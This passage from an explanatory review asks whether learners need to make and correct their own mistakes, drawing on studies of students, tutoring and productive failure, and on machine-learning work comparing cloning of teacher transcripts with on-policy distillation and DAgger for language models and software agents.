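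The evidence is mixed on whether help must address the learner's own mistake. The reading teachers' prompts suggest that it should, but the algebra students gained no more when the lesson matched their errors more closely. Perhaps the results differ because some learners can do the matching themselves. A physics student who has written an answer can compare it with a model answer to find where they differ. A child who reads "truck" as "milk" may not know which part of the word to check and so need someone to point to it.

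## Can someone else's mistakes stand in for one's own?

When a teacher corrects one pupil in front of a class, the other pupils hear the correction too. It is hard to tell in a classroom whether they learn as much from it as the pupil who made the mistake, because pupils who volunteer answers tend to differ from those who keep quiet. Metcalfe and Xu avoided this problem by having people take turns answering.

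### Three people on a video call

In each of three experiments, groups of three people joined a video call from separate rooms and heard 90 general-knowledge questions, each followed by the correct answer. For each of 60 questions, a randomly chosen person had to answer aloud before hearing the correct answer, while the other two listened. For the other 30, no one had to answer. Everyone later took a written test on all 90 questions.

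Whenever someone answered wrongly, all three people heard the same question, the same mistake and the same correction. Yet in all three experiments, people remembered more of the correct answers to questions they had answered themselves than to questions someone else had answered. The 30 questions that nobody answered help to show where this advantage came from:

| Experiment | People | Test | Answering, compared with just hearing the fact | Listening to someone else answer, compared with just hearing the fact |
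|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | After a five-minute puzzle | No reliable difference | Worse, if listeners knew they would not have to answer |
| 2 | 34 | A week later | Better | No reliable difference |
| 3 | 29 | After a five-minute puzzle, with the other people less visible during the call | Better, if people knew in advance that they would answer | No reliable difference |

In Experiment 1, the gap arose because hearing someone else's mistake made listeners do worse than if they had only heard the fact. In the other two experiments, hearing the mistake didn't reliably help. Listeners did about as well as if they had only heard the fact, and the gap arose because the people who answered did better.

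Metcalfe and Xu had expected some harm and tried to prevent it by giving every listener a reason to think of an answer. For half of the 60 questions, the experimenter waited a second or two after asking before naming the person who had to answer. In Experiment 1, listeners did as well after this wait as when they only heard the fact. In the other experiments, the wait made no reliable difference. On the final test, people repeated a mistake from the call, whether their own or someone else's, no more than about 3% of the time.

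Answering had a similar advantage over listening whether the answer was right or wrong. In Experiment 2, people who had answered wrongly later recalled the correct answer about 17 percentage points more often than people who had heard someone else answer wrongly. For right answers, the gap was about 16 points. These figures are less reliable than the overall result, because a person who answers correctly already knew the fact and a listener may not have. But they suggest that much of the benefit came simply from answering.

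In these experiments, the person who answered also made any mistake, so two things changed at once. An earlier experiment by Grimaldi and Karpicke, which Metcalfe and Xu describe, comes closer to separating them. People learned pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "beach". Those who first guessed the second word, and perhaps wrote "wave", remembered "beach" better than people who had only read the pair. But when the experimenters supplied the letters "wa" so that people had to complete the word as "wave", they remembered "beach" worse. They had still written a wrong answer, but the experimenters had chosen it. This suggests that a wrong answer helps only if it comes from the learner's own thinking.

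All of this concerns memory for single facts and word pairs. Other people's mistakes could be more useful for learning a skill or a concept. A listener may be able to see which step fails in a wrong formula or subtraction, and this can help them understand why the right answer is right. They usually can't learn this from a wrong answer to a trivia question.

### Failing, or watching someone fail

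Researchers can use productive failure to study this with material harder than facts. They can collect the failed solutions that students produce before a lesson, show them to other students, and test whether those students learn as much from the lesson as students who failed for themselves.

*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) compared two classes at a boys' school in Singapore. One class, with 31 boys, worked in groups on the problem of the three football strikers, and each group produced about seven solutions. The other class, with 23 boys, spent the same amount of time evaluating and ranking seven solutions from earlier students, which the researchers had rewritten for clarity. A teacher and an assistant checked that the boys understood these solutions. The same teacher then taught both classes about standard deviation.

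The two classes were equally good at calculating a standard deviation afterwards. But on questions about the flaws in poor solutions, the boys who had produced their own averaged 4.8 out of 10. The others averaged 3.4, even though they had just spent two lessons looking for such flaws.

*Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a larger comparison of the same kind, with 136 eighth-graders at two schools. Groups either produced their own solutions or evaluated six common ones. Again, students who had produced their own did better on understanding and on a related concept, and did equally well on calculation. They also reported more mental effort and more interest in learning the standard solution.

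Both studies compared whole classes, which may have differed in other ways. Kapur therefore ran a further experiment in which students were randomly assigned to their tasks and worked alone. Students who had failed for themselves learned most, followed by those who had studied other students' failures, and then those who had the lesson first. Kapur concludes that studying other people's failures is worthwhile when students can't experience their own.

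Researchers in Germany got different results with nearly the same problem. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021) randomly divided 173 students into three groups. One group spent 45 minutes trying to solve the problem. Another watched a video of a student thinking aloud while writing six incorrect solutions. The third saw only pictures of the finished solutions. Each class then had a lesson together, which covered typical wrong solutions before explaining the right one.

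| What students did before the lesson | Average score for understanding, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Tried to solve the problem | 2.2 |
| Watched another student try | 3.0 |
| Saw the other student's finished solutions | 2.5 |

The students who watched the video did reliably better than those who tried for themselves, but the difference was reliable only among students who did fairly well on a test of background knowledge, about 59% of those in the two groups. All three groups were about equally good at calculation. In a later experiment, reported in *Productive versus vicarious failure*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2022) found that trying for oneself and seeing another student's attempts were equally good preparation.

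### Why the results disagree

Hartmann and colleagues suspected that the students in Singapore had seen too little, because a finished formula doesn't show why its inventor tried it or came to dislike it. But their experiments give this idea little support. In their 2021 study, students who saw only the finished solutions did no worse than those who tried for themselves. And Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2020), in *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?*, found that watching the whole process was no better than seeing only the results.

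Group work might also have mattered. Most of the students who produced solutions in Singapore worked in groups, where someone else can suggest an idea when one person runs out, while the German students in the 2021 experiment worked alone. But students in Kapur's further experiment also worked alone and were randomly assigned to their tasks, and the results still favoured learning from their own failures. So neither group work nor the use of whole classes can fully explain the disagreement.

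A more promising explanation is that the German students who tried for themselves didn't try very much. They produced about three solutions each, and their best ones contained on average one of the four components of the right formula. The student in the video produced six, the best of which contained two components, so students who watched saw more and better failed solutions than the others produced. In Kapur's comparison of 136 students, those who evaluated solutions were given as many as groups usually produced. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that a student working alone in a class of about 20 can quietly stop when the problem gets too hard. The video continued for the full 45 minutes regardless of what the viewer did.

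The evidence on this explanation is mixed. Kapur found that students who produced more solutions later learned more, but there was no such relation among the 55 problem-solvers in the German experiment. The quality of the failures may not matter much either. Brand, Loibl and Rummel (2025), in *Prior knowledge activation as preparation prior to instruction*, gave 165 students failed attempts containing either many or few components of the right idea. Attempts with only some of the components were enough to prepare students for the lesson.

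Students may also pay more attention to the failures of someone like themselves. In the 2020 experiment, examples worked better when observers felt similar to the person in them. In 2021, the researchers matched the voice of the student in the video to the viewer's gender and described the student as similar in ability, whereas the boys in Kapur and Bielaczyc's experiment had sheets of paper with a solution on each.

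Students also think somewhat differently when they study someone else's attempts than when they try a problem themselves. Brand, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating learner characteristics and processes in productive failure and vicarious failure*, had some students think aloud while doing one or the other. The two groups' thinking overlapped a great deal, but those who studied attempts were more analytical, and those who solved the problem concentrated more on getting an answer. This may be why watching helped mainly students with more background knowledge. Students who don't have to come up with a solution have time to look for what is wrong with an attempt, but they need to know enough to work it out.

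These experiments suggest that students who can keep producing ideas benefit from doing so, while those who would soon give up may be better off watching someone who persists. The experiments don't show that students have to fail for themselves.

These experiments are less informative about corrections. In the German lessons, students who had failed and students who had watched a failure heard the same explanation of the same typical mistakes, and nobody responded to what a particular student had written. The experiments therefore tested whether students need to make an attempt before a general lesson, not whether a correction has to address their own mistake.

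### Mistakes on the page

Textbooks and teaching programs can also present other people's mistakes as erroneous examples, which are worked solutions that contain an error. A pupil might be shown 52 − 38 = 24, with the 2 turned into 12 but the 5 not reduced to 4, and asked to find the mistake. Unlike the failed solutions in Kapur's experiments, erroneous examples usually come after pupils have had some teaching on the subject.

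*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combines 177 results from 42 papers. On average, erroneous examples improved learning by 0.136 standard deviations, a small benefit that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. The benefit was larger when the materials explained the error or asked students to explain it than when they did neither.

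Explanation would matter to a pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger and writes 26. Seeing 24 marked wrong only teaches this pupil to reject an answer they would never have given, but an explanation that the extra ten in the units column has to come from the tens column teaches them something about borrowing. A pupil who had also answered 24 could perhaps manage with less explanation, because they would have a reason to wonder what was wrong with it.

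We can't tell from the average whether students learn as much from other people's mistakes as from their own. The papers compared studying erroneous examples with studying correct examples or solving problems, and a student who studies a correct example sees no mistake corrected. Solving problems is a closer comparison, provided that students find out where they went wrong.

Hartmann and colleagues describe two experiments, by Adams and colleagues in 2014 and McLaren and colleagues in 2015, in which students found and corrected the errors of fictitious pupils in a computer program. These students learned more mathematics than students who solved problems themselves and got feedback. This is some of the best evidence that other people's mistakes can be enough. But finding and correcting errors is demanding work, and a program's feedback on a wrong answer may demand much less. In the 2014 experiment,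 the students who corrected errors also became better at judging which of their own test answers were right, which could help anyone who has to learn without a tutor.

The University of Maine at Presque Isle (UMPI) bases its advice for teachers, *Wrong answers, right learning*, on another review, which covered 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science. UMPI warns that the benefit depends on how complex the task is and how much students already know. It recommends questions such as "Why is this step wrong?" and suggests using more error analysis as students gain expertise. This agrees with the German finding that students with more background knowledge gained most from watching someone fail. That is a problem for replacing tutors with recordings, because Wood thought that struggling learners needed tutors most.

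### Watching someone else's tutoring

In a recorded tutorial, the observer sees another student's mistakes and a tutor's response to them. The observer is close to a yoked control, since nothing the tutor said depends on the observer.

In *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone*, Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues (2011) summarise the experiment by Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008) that made this format well known. Some students solved physics problems with an expert tutor. Others watched recordings of those sessions while working on the same problems, either in pairs or alone. The pairs learned as much as the tutored students, but students who watched alone did not.

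*Comparing Learning From Observing and From Human Tutoring* (2014) reports a similar experiment in which students learned about diffusion, the process that spreads a drop of dye through water. In the method Chi and colleagues describe, five tutors, most of them inexperienced, each taught two university students and also recorded lectures on the same material. Twenty other students watched the tutoring and another 20 watched the lectures, all in pairs. All 40 observers had a workbook with the questions the tutored students had to answer, and they could pause or replay the video.

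On the harder questions, students who watched tutoring did about as well as the students who were tutored, while those who watched lectures made no reliable progress. But only ten students were tutored, so tutoring could have been better than watching by half a standard deviation without the experiment detecting it.

Observers learned more from tutoring adapted to another student than from lectures that weren't adapted to anyone in particular, even though the lectures covered more. Tutors explained about 15 of 20 important ideas when they lectured and about 11 when they tutored, although the tutored students brought up some of the others themselves. Tutors also adapted to the student they were teaching. Two tutoring sessions by the same tutor differed in length by nearly eight minutes on average, while two lectures differed by less than a minute and a half.

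Chi and colleagues looked for what had made the difference. Pairs who watched the tutored students make more mistakes did not learn reliably more. The correlation was 0.31, but with only ten pairs the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Learning was not reliably related to the amount of detailed feedback from the tutor or the number of searching questions either. Any of the three could still have a large effect.

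The observers' own activity was a better guide to how much they learned. Pairs who said more about diffusion to each other learned more, with a correlation of 0.50 across all 20 pairs. Pairs watching tutoring said more than pairs watching lectures, and they answered more of the 22 workbook questions in their own words instead of copying an answer from the video (about 17, compared with about 11). They also discussed the student's statements about twice as often as the tutor's. Perhaps people find it easier to question or improve another student's half-formed idea than an expert's finished one.

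Working with a partner matters for younger pupils too. Muldner and colleagues showed videos about diffusion to 65 eighth-graders and measured how much of the possible improvement each one made, so a pupil who went from 20% to 60% made half of it. Pupils who watched in pairs made 21% of the possible improvement on average, and those who watched alone made 5.5%. But hardly anyone improved on questions that went well beyond what the videos explained. The study had no tutored group, so it can't show whether the pairs learned as much as tutored pupils would have. In another experiment that Muldner and colleagues mention, pairs did no better than individuals, apparently because they hardly talked.

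These findings seem to clash with the German experiment, in which students watched a video alone and still learned more than those who tried for themselves. The results may differ because the German students then had a lesson from a teacher, so the video only had to prepare them for it. In the tutoring experiments, observers had only the video, and nobody explained afterwards what they had missed.

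The observers in the tutoring experiments had to answer the same questions as the tutored students. They must have made mistakes of their own, which they could correct with a partner's help or by comparing their answers with the video. So the observers did without a tutor's attention to their mistakes, but watching someone else's mistakes did not replace making their own.

The observers may have lost little by going without tailored help. Chi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which tutors could not explain anything or give feedback, only ask general questions such as "What were you thinking there?" Their students learned as much as students with ordinary tutoring. If tailored help adds little for the person who receives it, an onlooker can do without it too. But that study and the observing experiments involved people who could explain their ideas and judge an answer, so they provide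 little evidence about a small child who gets stuck on a word.

### When substitution works

For isolated facts, someone else's mistake is a poor substitute for one's own. A teacher who wants a class to remember a date could ask each student to write down a guess before revealing the answer, so that nobody has to learn from a classmate's mistake.

Other people's mistakes are more useful for learning concepts than for learning trivia, partly because many learners make the same few mistakes about a concept. Kapur and Hartmann's groups could each choose six or seven failed solutions to represent a whole class, because students keep inventing similar ones. An onlooker who has had the same idea can recognise it and learn what is wrong with it. Wrong guesses about trivia have less in common, and there is usually less to understand about why they are wrong.

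Onlookers also have to relate the other person's mistake to their own thinking. This is easier if they have background knowledge, have tried the same problem, are given an explanation of the error or have a partner to talk to. A learner with none of these is much worse off than one who has a tutor.

Most of these experiments used single questions or fairly short problems, in which one mistake had little chance to lead to another. So they are weak evidence that a partner or a good explanation would be enough in a longer task, where onlookers may never see the situations their own mistakes would produce.

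For a short task like 52 − 38, whether someone else's mistake can stand in for a pupil's own depends largely on which mistake the pupil makes. A pupil who forgets to reduce the tens digit could watch the recorded lesson about 24 and see the same mistake in someone else's work. A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger and writes 26 would probably need to try the sum first and compare work with a partner who knows how to borrow. If the partner makes the same mistake, the two could agree on 26, watch the whole correction and never notice that it addresses a different mistake.

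## Do models trained on transcripts fail on their own mistakes?

### Two players with the same history

Experiments on machines can give two learners exactly the same experience, which is impossible with people because even two students who watch the same tutorial have different pasts. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) built a yoked control from two game-playing programs, a design borrowed from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein. Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movements, and only that one learned to see properly.

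The programs learned Atari games such as Breakout and Space Invaders. Each program estimated how many points every possible move would eventually bring, and usually made the move with the highest estimate. The active program learned from its own games. The passive program had the same design but different random starting values, and it trained on the same examples from the active program's games, in the same order. It played only when the researchers tested it.

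Across 57 games, the passive program generally learned much less than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different moves in over 75% of situations on average. Their estimates were similar for the moves that the active program usually made, and differed more for the rest. If the active program overrates a bad move, it will soon make that move and get a poor result. If the passive program overrates a move that the active program hardly ever makes, the data contain almost nothing to correct the estimate.

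In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a program, copied it, and stopped training the original. The copy then trained on games the original played. Although the two started out identical, the copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

The gap narrowed considerably when 10% to 20% of the passive program's training data came from its own games, and it disappeared when half did.

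But the passive program had a harder job than a student copying a tutor. It had only a record of moves and scores, and had to estimate the value of moves that weren't in it. When Ostrovski and colleagues instead trained it to reproduce the active program's estimates, the gap shrank greatly and, in some games, closed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that learning from rewards takes some experience of one's own, but weaker evidence about imitation. Researchers have since asked the same question about language models, which can learn by copying a teacher's text.

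### From scheduled sampling to on-policy distillation

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to fix exposure bias back about a decade. In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces the correct previous word in the training text with the model's own guess. The next word to predict still comes from the original text, so it may not fit what the model wrote. A model that has just written that 2 minus 8 is 6 might have to continue with "so borrow a ten". Ranzato and colleagues moved to training on whole sequences in 2016. On-policy distillation, which two groups published in 2024, replaces the original text's next word with a teacher model's predictions. The student writes its own text, and at every point the teacher gives probabilities for what should come next, given that text and any errors in it. By 2026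 the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 were using versions with several teachers, while Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on transcripts that its teacher models had written, as Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*.

The two kinds of distillation also penalise different faults. Training on recorded text penalises the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher wrote, while training on the student's own text penalises it for writing something to which the teacher gives a low probability. A student that can subtract in one good way may therefore avoid the second penalty but not the first, because the teacher's transcripts also contain methods it can't manage.

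### Compressed models and long answers

Chen and colleagues studied exposure bias in compressed models. Engineers can compress a language model by storing each of its billions of numbers in two or three bits instead of 16. This makes every prediction slightly wrong. The usual fix is to train the compressed model to match the original on a fixed set of texts.

That repair worked much better for short answers than for long ones. The table gives averages for three models, each compressed to two degrees. Lengths are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time.

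| Test | Typical length of the original model's answer | Share of the original's score that the repaired model kept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | No writing needed | 86% |
| School mathematics | About 130 tokens | 56% |
| Short programs | About 130 tokens | 59% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | About 410 tokens | 27% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AMC23) | About 3,200 tokens | 16% |

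The tests with longer answers are also harder, so the pattern could partly reflect difficulty. The way the answers failed is better evidence of exposure bias. On 200 competition problems, the smallest repaired model hit the length limit 95% of the time, compared with 27% for the original model, and its answers ended in repetition 70% of the time, compared with 12%. Its text looked normal early on and deteriorated as the answer continued.

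Chen and colleagues then added on-policy distillation, with an uncompressed model as the teacher. The share of answers ending in repetition fell from 70% to 17%. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, not far below the original model's 27.2%.

To test whether any extra training would have helped, the researchers trained other copies of the repaired models for the same number of additional steps on answers written by the teacher. On-policy training scored higher in all 16 comparisons, across two models, two degrees of compression and four tests. In the most striking case, it reached 45.6% on competition mathematics, compared with 23.2% for training on the teacher's answers. Doubling or tripling the amount of training on the teacher's answers brought essentially no further gain.

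These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training a model on its own text, because the on-policy students also received a reward whenever their final answer was right. Both groups also used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, even though the best rate for one method can be a poor one for the other.

### How far software agents drift

Small departures can grow larger when a model acts as a software agent. To fix a bug, the agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits a patch, which can take up to 80 turns. Before each action, the model reads its earlier actions and their results. If it looks in the wrong file early on, that mistake stays in the text it reads on later turns.

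In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents stray from the expert they imitate. Their two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), had already trained on transcripts from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers collected 50 attempts per model on ten bugs. At each turn, they used another model to convert the whole record so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar records would get similar lists. They then measured the distance between the students' lists and the expert's.

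The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Different samples of the expert's own attempts stayed close together throughout, so the drift was not just random variation between attempts. But greater distance does not necessarily mean failure, because a student that looks for the bug in a different, equally sensible order also moves away from the expert. The measurement shows that the transcripts match the student's situation less well as it works, but a training experiment is needed to find out whether that does any harm.

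### Letting the expert finish

Lauffer and colleagues therefore created "on-policy expert corrections". The student starts a task, and at a randomly chosen turn, up to the 30th, the expert takes over and finishes it. Nobody tells the expert that another model did the earlier work. In one example, the student fails to find a bug in 29 turns, then the expert finds it, writes a patch and tests it.

They kept only the attempts that passed the software's tests, and trained the student to copy only the expert's turns. The student's turns stayed in the record as the situation to respond to. They then tested the 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports:

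| Additional training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert transcripts | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert transcripts | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert transcripts | 40.0% |

Training on the last mixture beat training on almost the same number of purely expert transcripts by 4 points, or 20 bugs. Early experiments had suggested that a mixture works better than either kind alone. This makes sense if complete transcripts teach the student how to do the task well from the beginning and corrections teach it what to do after a poor start.

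When Lauffer and colleagues trained the student to imitate its own turns as well as the expert's, it fixed only 31.8% of the bugs, about the same as before the training. When they trained it only on its own successful attempts, it got much worse. (Corrections helped the smaller student equally whether or not it also copied its own turns, and training on its own attempts alone made little difference.) An attempt can pass the tests despite many bad steps, and some successful attempts included long stretches of rereading the same files. Leaving these loops in the training data also hurt the student, which then fixed only 36.4% of the bugs.

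This fits poorly with the view that one's own attempts matter more than tailored help. The student's attempts were useful for producing situations for the expert to handle, but not as examples to copy. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts differently because it also makes the steps of failed attempts less likely, so these results aren't direct evidence against it.

The timing of the handover seemed to matter a little. Training on handovers in the first seven turns led to a score of 31.0%, compared with 32.6% for handovers after turn 15. The difference is only eight bugs, but we would expect later handovers to help more if the student needs most help where it has drifted furthest.

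### DAgger for software agents

Li and colleagues came closer to the original DAgger. Their teacher, the 30-billion-parameter coding model Qwen3-Coder, generated an action at every turn, whether or not that action was carried out. The students were two smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained them on up to 2,338 repair tasks and tested them on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would run on their system.

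For comparison, they trained the same students in three other ways. The first was cloning only the teacher transcripts that passed the tests. The second used outcome rewards on 293 tasks, and the third used on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues also tried a variant in the style of AggreVaTe, where the student starts and the teacher finishes, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' handovers.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
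|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome rewards | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's transcripts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the best of the three baselines, by 3.9 and 3.6 points for the two students, or about 18 and 17 tasks. On a separate set of 100 tasks, it led by only one task for the smaller student and three for the larger.

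Learning only from someone else's transcripts put students at a disadvantage on these tasks, but it still produced most of the improvement. Cloning raised the smaller student's score by 11.7 points and DAgger raised it by 16.1, so transcripts alone achieved nearly three-quarters of DAgger's gain. The proportion was about the same for the larger student.

Li and colleagues also measured how closely the smaller student's choices matched the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 but then rose to 0.126, so more training on the teacher's transcripts eventually made the student less like the teacher in these situations. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The theory of covariate shift predicts this pattern, although the changes are small.

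DAgger's advantage over on-policy distillation was largest early in training. After about 3,000 training examples, the smaller student solved 20 of 100 test tasks with DAgger and 13 with on-policy distillation. This supports the paper's argument that a weak student needs the teacher's help with its first attempts.

These are small research models, so we can infer little about leading systems from their scores. The benchmark's value for ranking those systems is also in dispute. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI in February 2026, the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws matter less when the students being compared began as the same model and faced the same tasks. But faulty tests still add noise, and a lead of 17 or 18 tasks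 is not large enough for us to ignore that noise.

### When transcripts do just as well

The best evidence on the other side comes from Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University, who suspected that researchers had been comparing on-policy training with badly tuned cloning. They studied a common way to build a model with several skills. Developers train separate copies of a base model to be experts in different subjects, then use those experts to teach a fresh copy.

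Xie and colleagues did this with four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. In one setting, the experts specialised in mathematics, following instructions and querying databases. In the other, all three experts did interactive tasks: household chores in a text-based world, shopping on a simulated website and querying databases. The researchers trained students by cloning, on-policy distillation and two methods in between, and searched for the best learning rate for each.

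All four methods worked about equally well. For the largest model, students recovered 97% to 99% of the experts' improvement over the base model. Across all the models, the best and worst methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points in the first setting and 4.6 in the second, and no method was consistently ahead. Cloning worked well even on the interactive tasks, where early mistakes should do the most damage.

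Cloning also took much less compute. Training the largest model on-policy took 383 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) in the first setting and 416 in the second, compared with 26 and 18 for cloning. Producing the transcripts for cloning took another 14 and 45 GPU-hours. Even if all of that time is counted toward a single clone, on-policy training took about ten times as many GPU-hours in the first setting and seven times as many in the second. In practice, developers can use the same transcripts for many training runs.

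One of the two choices that made the clones strong was the learning rate, which changed the largest clone's score by up to 11.3 points. The best rate for the methods that use recorded text was about five times the best rate for on-policy methods, so comparing them at the same rate may put one at a disadvantage. This is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' 16 wins. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 for nearly all of their on-policy training and for the matched training on recorded text, although the original repair had used 0.00002.

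The other choice was to discard transcripts in which the expert failed. This added 6.5 to 7 points to the share of the experts' gains that clones recovered, but made little difference to on-policy students, which don't copy the transcripts.

Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons with these improvements. On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all of them, but by much less:

| Task | Published lead, in points | Lead in the repeated comparison |
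|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and following instructions | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| School mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Household chores in a text-based world | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics with a programming tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

In the household study, the clone that Xie and colleagues retrained scored 65.7% even before tuning, compared with the published 28.8%. This may be partly because they trained it on every action in each transcript, whereas the standard software used only the last message. For three of the four comparisons, they chose settings using the same tests they report, which can make results look slightly too good. They did not repeat the studies by Lauffer and colleagues or Li and colleagues, so we don't know how much of those leads would remain.

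### Why a low loss can be enough

A clone can keep up even though it never practises recovering from its mistakes. Xie and colleagues explain this in terms of the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

At each step of the teacher's transcript, the student divides its probability among everything it might write next. Any probability it gives to steps the teacher wouldn't take leaves less for the steps the teacher would take. A tendency to stray therefore raises the loss, even though the transcripts never show a student straying.

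Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, added up over all the steps of a transcript and averaged over the teacher's transcripts. It is the part of the training loss that the student could in principle remove. If P is the teacher's rate of success when it does the tasks itself and Q is the student's, then

|P − Q| ≤ √(D/2).

If D is 0.02, the student's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the teacher's on the student's own attempts, including all the situations its actions produce. The same limit applies if D comes from on-policy training, where the divergence is taken in the other direction and added up over the student's text. So a low enough loss of either kind keeps the student's success rate close to the teacher's.

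Length affects the ceiling because D sums the divergence over every step in the transcript. With a divergence of 0.001 per token, an answer of 100 tokens gives a D of 0.1 and a ceiling of about 22 points. An answer of 2,000 tokens gives a D of 2 and a ceiling of 100 points, which is no guarantee. To keep the ceiling at 10 points over 2,000 tokens, the student would need an average divergence of 0.00001 per token.

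Foster and colleagues' earlier result rests on the similar idea that a student who rarely leaves the teacher's path has little need to know how to act elsewhere. The argument doesn't cover how well the student performs when it does leave.

The student must also be able to reach such a low loss. Each expert is the base model after further training, so the student, which starts as a fresh copy of the same model, could in principle become identical to any one of them. It might not be able to match several experts at once, but Xie and colleagues found that a single model trained by reinforcement learning on all the subjects together made most of the separate experts' gains, so one model evidently had the capacity for them. The loss must also be low on new tasks, since a student could memorise the training transcripts and still stray on a problem it hasn't seen.

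### When the student cannot become the teacher

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the role of the shared base model more directly. They improved a model by reinforcement learning, then used the improved version as the teacher and the original as the student. Cloning matched the teacher's performance on number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than cloning.

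They then had students clone answers from other sources, including, for school mathematics, a far stronger DeepSeek model that solves over 95% of the problems. Those students fell well short. The comparison didn't include on-policy distillation from the stronger model, so it shows that cloning can fail when the teacher is too strong for the student to match, but not that on-policy training would have succeeded.

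The paper's theory explains how on-policy training could help even on a task with only one step, where errors cannot accumulate. Suppose an expert, asked for 52 − 38, almost always writes just "14", but a small student can get the right answer only by writing out the borrowing. The student can't learn from most of the expert's answers. If the expert writes out the borrowing once in 200 times, the student needs about 200 transcripts for each example it can learn from.

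Let C be how many times more likely the best available student is than the expert to give a particular answer, taking the answer for which this ratio is largest. Here C is 200. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, any method that learns only from n recorded answers will fall short of the best available student by an amount proportional to

C × log(N)/n,

up to a maximum of 1, where N is the number of candidate policies. When the student can represent the expert, C is 1, and the expression has much the same form as Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning. When it can't, C can be as large as you like.

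With on-policy training, the student writes out its own borrowing, and the teacher assigns a probability to each version. This works only if, among the answers this student can produce, the teacher assigns a higher probability to correct working than to incorrect working. A high score for the teacher itself doesn't guarantee that. When Zhang and colleagues trained one small model on-policy with each of two teachers of the same size, its score on competition mathematics rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher but only to 27.1% with the other.

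### A bigger teacher, a longer task

Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests that on-policy training should do better as the gap between student and teacher grows. Xie and colleagues found the opposite on the tasks they trained for. They gave a student with 1.7 billion parameters teachers with 8 billion:

| | Share of the teachers' gains recovered | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects: cloning | 92.5% | 9.2 |
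| Mixed subjects: on-policy distillation | 77.4% | 2.3 |
| Interactive tasks: cloning | 99.3% | 14.8 |
| Interactive tasks: on-policy distillation | 73.3% | 3.3 |

Perhaps the on-policy students never attempted some of what the larger teachers could do. A teacher that only comments on a student's attempts can't teach a method the student never tries, whereas a transcript shows the whole method. This would also explain why Li and colleagues got better results when the teacher took many of the early turns, and why Lauffer and colleagues kept complete transcripts in their mixture. Human tutors face a similar limit, but when comments aren't enough they can demonstrate the method, which is the top level of Wood's ladder.

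Clones of the larger teachers became much worse at tasks outside their training. On-policy students mostly adjusted things they already did, which may be why they lost less. A developer who cares only about the trained tasks might still choose the clone. These results come from one student model and one family of models, so they may not hold for larger or less similar teachers.

A wide gap can therefore favour either method. A student that can produce decent attempts but can't imitate the teacher's style needs comments on those attempts, while a student whose attempts are hopeless first needs to see good examples.

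Length alone doesn't separate the successes from the failures either. Cloning still worked on Xie and colleagues' interactive tasks but did worse on the software repairs, though both involve many turns. As in the T²ε bound, length multiplies whatever error remains at each step. A student that shares its teacher's base model can bring that error close to zero, so length matters little. A compressed model can't remove its error completely, because the coarse storage disturbs every prediction, so its long answers fail.

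### Room to recover

Corrections are also more useful when someone can still fix the mistake. Software repair seems forgiving because an agent can reread a file or undo an edit. When Lauffer and colleagues let the expert finish the larger student's attempts, 62% succeeded on the first set of training tasks. Working alone on tasks from the same collection, the student succeeded in about 36% of its attempts. So the expert could often recover from a bad start, which gave the student something to learn from.

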